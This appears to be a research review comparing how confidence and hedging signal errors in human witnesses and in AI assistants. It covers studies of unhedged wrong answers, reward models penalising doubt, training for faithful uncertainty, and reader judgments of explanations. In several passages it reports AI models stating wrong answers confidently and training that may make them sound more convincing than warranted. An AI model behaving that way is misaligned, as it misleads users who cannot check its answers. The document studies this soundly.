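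Confidence does not always predict accuracy. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) tested children and adults who had seen an event for different lengths of time, and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy, possibly because people don't allow enough for a poor view when they judge their own memories. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026) notes that in many experiments confidence has grown when accuracy did not, and that a confident witness may easily sway police officers and jurors.

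Listeners can correct for overconfidence if they find out about a speaker's mistakes. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) and Vullioud and colleagues (2017) in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Trust in speakers who had hedged held up better after an error.

The correction is only possible once someone discovers the error, which may take months, as it does with lies. Until then, the confident speaker has the advantage. A single exposed error gives the listener a reason to trust all of the speaker's other confident claims less, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

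### Honest errors compared with lies

People are not clearly better at spotting honest errors than at spotting lies. The listeners who judged witnesses by voice did about as badly as people who judge lies. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, observers watched videos of people recalling emotional events and correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones. With the same conversion as before, this gives an AUC of about 0.59, slightly higher than for lies.

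People who deal with a witness in person may do somewhat better. In *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, lineup administrators' confidence in a witness had a correlation of 0.30 with the witness's accuracy when the witness picked someone, and 0.18 when the witness picked no one. Both figures are higher than the correlation of less than 0.1 for a single verdict about a lie, although a graded rating captures more than a yes-or-no verdict. A 15-minute briefing on signs of accuracy made little difference.

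Honest doubt has a different advantage over lies, which is that the speaker can choose to reveal it. Suppose a speaker doubts a share $q_W$ of their wrong answers and a share $q_R$ of their right ones, and puts a share $w$ of those doubts into words. If they are equally likely to voice any of their doubts and never hedge for other reasons, the AUC of their hedges is:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w\,(q_W - q_R)}{2}$$

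A speaker who doubts 60% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones would have an AUC of 0.70 if they voiced every doubt, 0.60 if they voiced only half of their doubts, and 0.50 if they voiced none.

Hedging out of politeness also makes each expression of doubt less informative. If the same speaker voiced every doubt but also hedged a quarter of their remaining answers at random, the AUC would be 0.65 instead of 0.70.

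A speaker who expects their mistakes to be discovered can protect their reputation by hedging, while one whose mistakes are rarely discovered may gain more by hiding their doubts. Even a completely open speaker can reveal only the doubts they have, so a witness who is certain of a false memory will express none. If a speaker doubts their right answers as often as their wrong ones, those doubts predict errors no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however willing the speaker is to share them.

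## Whether AI assistants hedge more when they are wrong

In 2023, AI models rarely gave any sign of how sure they were. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. When simply asked the questions, the models used words about certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers.

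They also tried 48 other prompts, most of which told the model to express its certainty. The models then used strengtheners and hedges much more often, with strengtheners in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Among these answers alone, the wording predicts correctness with an AUC of about 0.60. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but nearly half of the answers that sounded certain were also wrong, and users seldom ask an assistant to hedge.

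### Hedges that nobody asked for

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models hedge without being asked to. In May 2026, they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question had a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

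The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. The table shows approximate numbers of answers, calculated from the reported percentages. It leaves out replies in which a model declined to answer or only asked for more information.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40% |
| All | 651 | 518 | 44% |

The correlation between hedging and being wrong is about 0.18, half as large as in the earlier example with ten answers. Sadi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.56. A reader who relied only on this wording, and interpreted it perfectly, would therefore tell right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as people tell truths from lies.

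Hedged AI answers had about 2.6 times higher odds of being wrong than unhedged ones. By comparison, one hedge from an eyewitness to the filmed stabbing raised the odds of an error by a factor of about 1.9. But three quarters of the wrong AI answers had no hedge. A user who rejected every hedged answer would avoid 128 errors and lose 72 right answers, which raises the share of good decisions from 56% to 60%, but they would still accept 390 wrong answers.

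The problem is clearest for the questions with missing details, because a model has to guess what the question is about to answer it. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer these questions 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

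The study included no commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely," which may have discouraged hedging, and they counted words such as "likely" as milder than a hedge. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The five models also differed, with Gemma 4 31B hedging 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super 18%.

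Models may mention problems more often when a question has no answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), models mentioned the underlying problem in 42% (Phi) to 70% (Claude) of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions. These rates are much higher than the 25% in the study by Sadi and colleagues, but mentioning a specific problem with a question is different from expressing general doubt. The rates also cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often models raise problems with questions they answer correctly.

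*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) also found that hedges were useful but often missing. It tested a system that separately states the model's answer based on its own knowledge. These statements were less accurate when their hedges expressed more doubt. But 67% of the answers from the version built on Qwen contained no hedge, compared with 29% from the Llama version.

### Hedges on request

Later models did better than those of 2023 when researchers asked them to express their certainty in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Every prompt included ten sample answers, half confident and half doubtful, to get the models to use similar wording. Native speakers rated the wording of GPT-4o's answers as weak,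 moderate or strong.

Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. In English, 11% were wrong, compared with about 19% of all its answers. In Mandarin, the figures were 18% and about 24%. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were therefore somewhat more likely to be right than its answers overall. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so strong wording didn't indicate accuracy. The larger model was wrong in 39% of its strongly worded answers and the smaller one in 49%.

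The wording also followed the habits of each language. In Mandarin, 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were strong, compared with 42% in English, while in Japanese 59% were weak. Yet GPT-4o was almost equally accurate in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%), so users can't tell from the difference in tone which language's answers to trust. The weak wording in Japanese resembles the hedging that people do out of politeness.

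How much a model hedges may also depend on the situation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. People, by contrast, tend to hedge more when the consequences are serious.

A model's hedges could also carry information that ordinary readers misinterpret. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this by collecting the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases, from "impossible" (0) through "toss-up" (0.50) to "definite" (0.99). They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases while answering questions in mathematics, science and medicine. They treated the probability people gave each phrase as the model's confidence and calculated the AUC.

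The AUC was better than chance (0.5) in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AUC was below 0.5. There, someone who gave the words their usual meanings would have been slightly more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

The researchers then created VOCAL, a method that learns a confidence value for each phrase a particular model uses. It takes many of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, and finds the values that best predict which answers are right. For rare phrases, it also uses data from phrases with similar meanings. The learned values differed substantially from the human ones. For instance, "possible" signaled much less uncertainty from the models than it does from people.

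With these values, the wording of a single answer predicted errors about as well as methods that ask the model the same question several times. Unlike in the earlier example with only hedged and plain answers, learning a value for each phrase can also improve the AUC here, because a reader may have ranked some phrases in the wrong order. However, VOCAL learns from large numbers of marked answers, which most users don't have.

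### The internal confidence behind a hedge

Learning how confident a model is when it uses a particular hedging phrase is useful only if the phrase keeps the same meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such phrases do in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and compared each phrase with the model's internal confidence.

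They measured internal confidence by asking each question 20 more times and having another model check whether the new answers contradicted the original one. A sentence that none of the new answers contradict has a confidence of 1, and one that they all contradict has a confidence of 0. The *marker internal confidence* of a phrase is the average over all the sentences that contain it:

$$\text{MIC}(\text{phrase}) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{conf}(s)$$

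Here $S$ is the number of sentences with the phrase, and $\text{conf}(s)$ is the model's internal confidence in sentence $s$. Suppose a model writes "I think" in four trivia answers, and 18, 15, 13 and 10 of the 20 new answers agree with them. The confidences are 0.90, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50, so "I think" has a marker internal confidence of 0.70 for trivia. The researchers also calculated a value for sentences with no hedge. An imaginary model might have these values on two kinds of question:

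| Wording | Trivia | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "Probably" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I think" | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A reader who learned from trivia that "probably" means 0.80 would be too optimistic by 0.30 about science. The phrases also rank differently in the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The agreement comes entirely from the sentences without a hedge. Excluding them leaves two phrases in opposite orders, which gives a correlation of −1.

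The real models had similar problems. Liu and Cohan used the average value of each phrase to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. For new questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. For questions from a different set, the errors were larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. The table shows the results for five of the models.

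| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Dispersion | Rank correlation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Dispersion, the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their average, measures how much the phrases differ from one another within a question set. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models. If GPT-5's phrases had an average value of 0.80, for example, they would typically differ from it by only about 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but that may be partly because its phrases all had nearly the same value, and such phrases are of little use even if their meanings are stable.

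The rank correlations look more encouraging, but they depend heavily on the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was an exception and stayed at about 0.78. So with most of these models, a reader can learn more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is.

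Question difficulty explains some of the drift between tasks. For several models, the same phrase, such as "I think", went with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. People similarly take "likely" to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event. Readers could allow for difficulty if they knew how hard a question was for the model, but most users don't.

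A model can also have high internal confidence in a wrong answer. Liu and Cohan found that wrong answers generally contained phrases with lower values. But a model that gives the same wrong answer all 21 times gets an internal confidence of 1, so stating that answer without a hedge would match its confidence perfectly. The experiment covered only short answers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and models might choose their words differently in a long conversation.

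### Percentages and refusals

Because hedges are vague, some researchers ask models for a number instead. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state the probability that each of their answers was right. The stated probabilities averaged 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right.

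The models were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. The researchers created LifeEval to test this directly. They give a model a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

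On LifeEval, the stated confidence of models that reason step by step before answering had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Their expected calibration error was also lower, at 0.04 compared with 0.15. But LifeEval makes the difficulty of each question obvious, since a range of 20 years is easier to hit than a range of one. A question about someone's dissertation contains no such clue to its difficulty.

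Well-calibrated percentages also do little to help users, because assistants do not normally include them in their answers. The researchers excluded 54 replies in which models said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring such replies.

The clearest way to express doubt is to decline to answer, which prevents some errors but also withholds some right answers. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Such results measure how often a model attempts an answer, but not whether it hedges the answers it is least sure of.

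### Why hedges are rare

One likely cause is how companies turn a language model into an assistant. They start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and train it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

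Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. The base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than strengtheners, while the models trained on human feedback did the opposite. In the GPT-3 family, they also tested a model trained on examples but not yet on human feedback. It still favored hedges, which suggests the change came from the feedback stage.

They then tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. The replies were only openings, such as "I think it's," with no city named, so the scores depended on the wording alone. Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

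$$P(\text{plain preferred to hedged}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.03 - (-1.86))}} \approx 0.997$$

If this reward model follows the usual formula, its scores imply that people would almost always choose the plain opening over the hedged one. The raters' preferences were much weaker. In the datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Raters did not favor strengtheners over plain statements, so their preference seems to come more from a dislike of doubt than from a liking for certainty. The unfinished openings were unusual inputs for a reward model, which may explain part of the gap between its scores and the raters' choices.

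Even a mild preference for answers without hedges matters if raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, because they will reject honest hedges along with unnecessary ones. If a model had the same doubts as the speaker in the earlier example and voiced all of them, its hedges would predict its errors with an AUC of 0.70. If training led it to voice only one in ten, the AUC would be 0.52.

This explanation is based on models from 2023 and earlier and one public reward model. Companies generally keep the reward models for their commercial assistants private, so it is hard to tell how strong the penalty is today. Other causes are also possible. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Rathi and colleagues mention the text that models first learn from. People in online forums often ask questions confidently and answer them with hedges,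 so a model may learn to link confident words with not knowing the answer.

### Training models to hedge honestly

If training can remove hedges, it should also be able to restore them. The simplest approach, though, is to change the model's instructions. A method called MetaFaith tells the model that it is good at recognizing its own uncertainty and should express it. Another method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, trains the model on sample answers with hedges that match its internal confidence, but the trained model tends to repeat the same few phrases and sentence patterns.

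Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used rewards instead in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. In the first of the method's two stages, the model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence number to each sentence. Training rewards answers whose numbers are close to the model's internal confidence. It also rewards correct answers, so that the model does not become less accurate.

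The model must also predict how well its numbers match its internal confidence. The researchers score this prediction as follows:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

$F_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of sentences whose numbers are close enough to the model's internal confidence, and $F_{\text{predicted}}$ is the model's prediction of that share. If the model predicts 0.9 and the true share is 0.5, $Z$ is 0.84. When an answer's numbers match better than average, the method multiplies that part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$, which is 1.84 here and 2 for a perfect prediction. The model therefore learns most from answers whose numbers match its internal confidence well and for which it predicts the share accurately.

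In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. The researchers trained small models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on ten datasets. They scored how well the wording matched the models' internal confidence, where 1 is a perfect match. On an older version of this measure, wording unrelated to confidence would score 0.5.

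| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning and rewriting | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Even with the MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so the new method made small models better at this than much larger ones. The older training method reduced Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38%, while the new method left it at 57%. The self-prediction seems to be important. In a comparison that used only the confidence numbers, reinforcement learning without it left Qwen slightly worse than the original model, at 0.51.

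Human evaluators chose the new hedges over those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness and other qualities. Both sets of answers contained hedges, so this does not show that people would choose a hedged answer over a plain one. If people prefer plain answers, later training the same model on their preferences might remove the hedges.

A developer can also leave the assistant as it is and add hedges afterward. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model a finished answer and a list of hedges for the desired level of confidence, then asks it to rewrite the answer without changing its meaning. The confidence level assigned to each hedge comes from the judgments of several language models. This is a weakness if the hedges are for people, because models and people do not always attach the same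 probability to a phrase.

The main limitation of honest hedging is that it reflects only the model's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured how well the two matched with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and giving 50% confidence to every answer would score 0.25. After training, Qwen scored 0.19 and Llama 0.26. Llama's hedges now matched its internal confidence much more closely, but that confidence scored slightly worse than a constant 50% would have.

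## Judging an assistant's answers from its explanations

Assistants rarely hedge unless someone asks them to, but they usually explain their answers. A reader who cannot check an answer might still judge it by whether the reasons make sense, but a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

In two main experiments with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge answers from explanations. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, models that date from 2022 to 2024. Current assistants make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so the results are better evidence about how people judge answers than about how reliable today's assistants are.

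### How the experiment worked

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics and world history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For multiple-choice answers, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true."

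The researchers then showed each model its own answer and asked for an explanation. Each participant read 40 questions with the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

Each model wrote its explanation after choosing an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this order may itself make the explanations overconfident, since a model tends to continue a text in a way that fits what is already there. Similarly, people sometimes overrate an option because they have chosen it.

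The researchers also picked questions so that the models' internal confidence ranged roughly evenly from low to high. Participants therefore saw many more low-confidence answers than they normally would. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM2 on 50%.

### The discrimination gap and the calibration gap

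In the first experiment, 122 people rated answers with ordinary explanations. The table compares their ratings with the models' internal confidence.

| Model | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The discrimination gap is the difference between the two AUCs. For all three models, internal confidence contained much more information about errors than readers got from the explanations.

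The calibration gap is the equivalent difference in how well confidence matches accuracy. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the journal version of the study, Steyvers described this gap as a disconnect between what models know and what people think the models know. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were mostly overconfident, often giving high ratings to answers that were much less likely to be right than those ratings implied.

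The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. Someone who expected GPT-4o to be right 85% of the time would have been roughly right about its usual accuracy on trivia, but overconfident in this experiment. The choice matters less for PaLM2, which was right about as often on the full set of questions (51%) as on the selected ones.

People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of similar questions right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

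### AI answers compared with lies

The readers' AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 is slightly higher than the 0.56 derived earlier for people judging lies. Both are much closer to the AUC for guessing than to that of the models' internal confidence. In terms of d′, the distance between the two bell curves, the scores are between 0.3 and 0.4 for readers of explanations, 0.20 for people judging lies, and about 1 for internal confidence.

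The tasks were too different for the small advantage over lie judgments to show that AI errors are easier to spot than lies. Most judges of lies watched a stranger for under a minute and answered "lie" or "truth," whereas readers of explanations gave a probability. Readers could also use the question itself, since a difficult physics question is a reason to doubt the answer, whatever the explanation looks like. People who judge a stranger's story seldom have such a clue.

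The selection of questions also limits the comparison, since a different mix of easy and hard questions could change the readers' AUC. The selection probably did not create the discrimination gap, because internal confidence did about as well or better on the larger sets from which the researchers chose the questions, with an AUC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.73 for PaLM2 and 0.85 for GPT-4o. But no readers rated those larger sets, so the readers' AUC on them is unknown.

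Statistical formulas that combine several cues to lying reach an AUC of about 0.74, close to the figures for internal confidence. But the formulas use cues in the message, which a human judge could in principle notice, whereas readers can't see a model's internal confidence. Readers may have done badly because the explanations contained no signs of the models' uncertainty, or because readers missed the signs.

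### What hedges and length do to readers

The second experiment tested how readers respond when the doubt is explicit. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Each version began with "I am sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure," followed by the answer, such as A. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the statement of confidence and the answer, without reasons.

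Each of the 179 participants saw each question in only one of its nine versions. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in every version, regardless of the model's internal confidence in the answer.

With all three models, "somewhat sure" lowered readers' confidence compared with "sure," and "not sure" lowered it further. The Bayes factor for each drop was above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording had an effect than if it had none.

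Some of this effect may come from the rest of the explanation, because the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure. One short explanation began with doubt about answer A and ended with the claim that D was correct. But the result held in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in more varied language to sound more or less certain.

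Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the longer explanations did not appear to make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for an expression of confidence alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

These readers had no reasons to evaluate, so the 0.57 must reflect what they could tell from the question, the answer and their own knowledge. The explanations added nothing measurable.

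Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 from the first experiment. A likely reason is that the hedges in the second experiment had nothing to do with whether the answer was right (in the lens model, a cue validity of about zero), so readers who relied on them added noise to their judgments.

Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They point to similar findings elsewhere. For example, people find longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive even when the extra length adds no information. If the people who rate answers during training also prefer long explanations, developers may be training assistants to sound more convincing than they should.

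### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Since readers respond to hedges, their judgments should improve if the hedges reflect the model's internal confidence. The researchers tested this with a simple rule. For an answer with internal confidence $p$, it chooses the wording as follows:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"I am not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"I am somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"I am sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

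The thresholds for GPT-3.5 were $\theta_1 = 0.65$ and $\theta_2 = 0.75$. An answer with an internal confidence of 0.60 would get "I am not sure," one with 0.70 "I am somewhat sure," and one with 0.90 "I am sure."

The researchers simulated an assistant that followed this rule by reusing ratings from the second experiment, so no participant actually used one. They kept a rating only if the participant had seen the wording that the rule would have chosen based on the model's internal confidence. For the answer with a confidence of 0.60, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure." Because the three levels of confidence were about equally common, roughly a third of the ratings would have remained. They then calculated the AUC and ECE from the remaining ratings.

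| Model | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording | ECE, ordinary explanations | ECE, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence closed about a third of the discrimination gap for PaLM2, half for GPT-4o and two thirds for GPT-3.5. It also improved calibration for all three models. Three phrases cannot express every difference in confidence, so some gap would probably remain even if readers relied only on those phrases.

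These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings. But averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's explanations still gave readers an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations.

A larger uncertainty is how people would respond to an assistant that always followed the rule. The participants saw hedges unrelated to accuracy, and nobody told them whether an answer was right. Regular users of such an assistant might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or they might tire of "I am not sure" and start ignoring it.

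### Why recognizing doubtful answers did not help

After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants answered the question themselves. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When the researchers applied the matching rule, participants were better at recognizing which of the model's answers were likely to be wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate.

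A doubtful answer can still be the best one available. Suppose a model's answer to a question with $k$ options has a probability $p$ of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject and switches to one of the other options at random will be right with probability:

$$\frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

With four options and $p = 0.40$, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong than right. But the other three options average only a 20% chance each, so switching to one of them at random would halve the reader's chance of being right. With four options, switching at random helps only when $p$ is below 25%.

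Readers who know something about a subject can do better than chance when they reject a model's answer, but they improve on the model only if their own answers are right more often. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Switching at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants did have some relevant knowledge. Because they changed only 18% of answers, the six-point difference lowered their overall accuracy by about one point, which is close to the small difference between their accuracy and the models'.

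### Later experiments on hedges and length

Newer studies have mostly tested one part of this design at a time. The effect of hedges seems easiest to reproduce. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions with step-by-step reasons. They added a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation to the end of some answers and left the others unchanged. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with the certain sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. The questions were easy, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast, which may explain the high acceptance even with the hesitant sentence.

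A more confident tone does not always make an AI response more persuasive. In a preregistered experiment, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. The detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and citations, which gave readers better grounds for being persuaded than length alone would.

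People may also catch mistakes more often in medium-length responses than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to critical thinking questions. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the response was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long.

This is weak evidence that medium-length responses are best. Only seven of the 15 responses were wrong, so each length had just a few wrong ones, and the researchers grouped responses by their existing length instead of writing each one at three lengths. Some errors may have been easier to spot. The researchers also planted the errors in the conclusions and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice that the two did not match.

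### Later experiments on explanations

Two experiments compared answers with and without explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and responses written mostly by GPT-4o. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

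People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, where the wrong answer sounds more plausible. The researchers had also asked the model to explain why each answer was correct, whether or not it was, so right and wrong answers came with similar justifications.

Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. But participants clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time.

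Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a newer kind of model called a reasoning model, which writes out a long text called a reasoning trace before it answers. The researchers recruited high school graduates to judge its answers to university entrance exam problems that were mostly too hard for them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

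Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives the AUC calculated from these rates, using the same method as for lies.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.54 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.66 |
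| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.61 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.65 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations mainly persuaded them. The table only partly supports this. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The group that saw arguments for and against did accept the fewest wrong answers.

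Each group made only about 200 judgments, so chance could explain most of these differences. Chance could easily account for the gap between the group that saw only the answer, which judged 54% of the answers correctly, and the two best groups, which judged 60% correctly. It is still possible that explanations from reasoning models help readers more than those from GPT-3.5 did.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they felt the explanation had helped. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

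### Flaws that readers can see

Readers do better when the flaw is visible in the explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation, with an image and an explanation. Some explanations contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of the explanations that had none.

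These rates are much better than any in the experiments on factual answers, but participants could check the invented details against the image, whereas someone who asks about an obscure dissertation has nothing to check the answer against.

A confident tone lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one. It had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. The tone may have made them less alert to errors, or just less willing to report them.

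Explanations can also contain contradictions that no one planted. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

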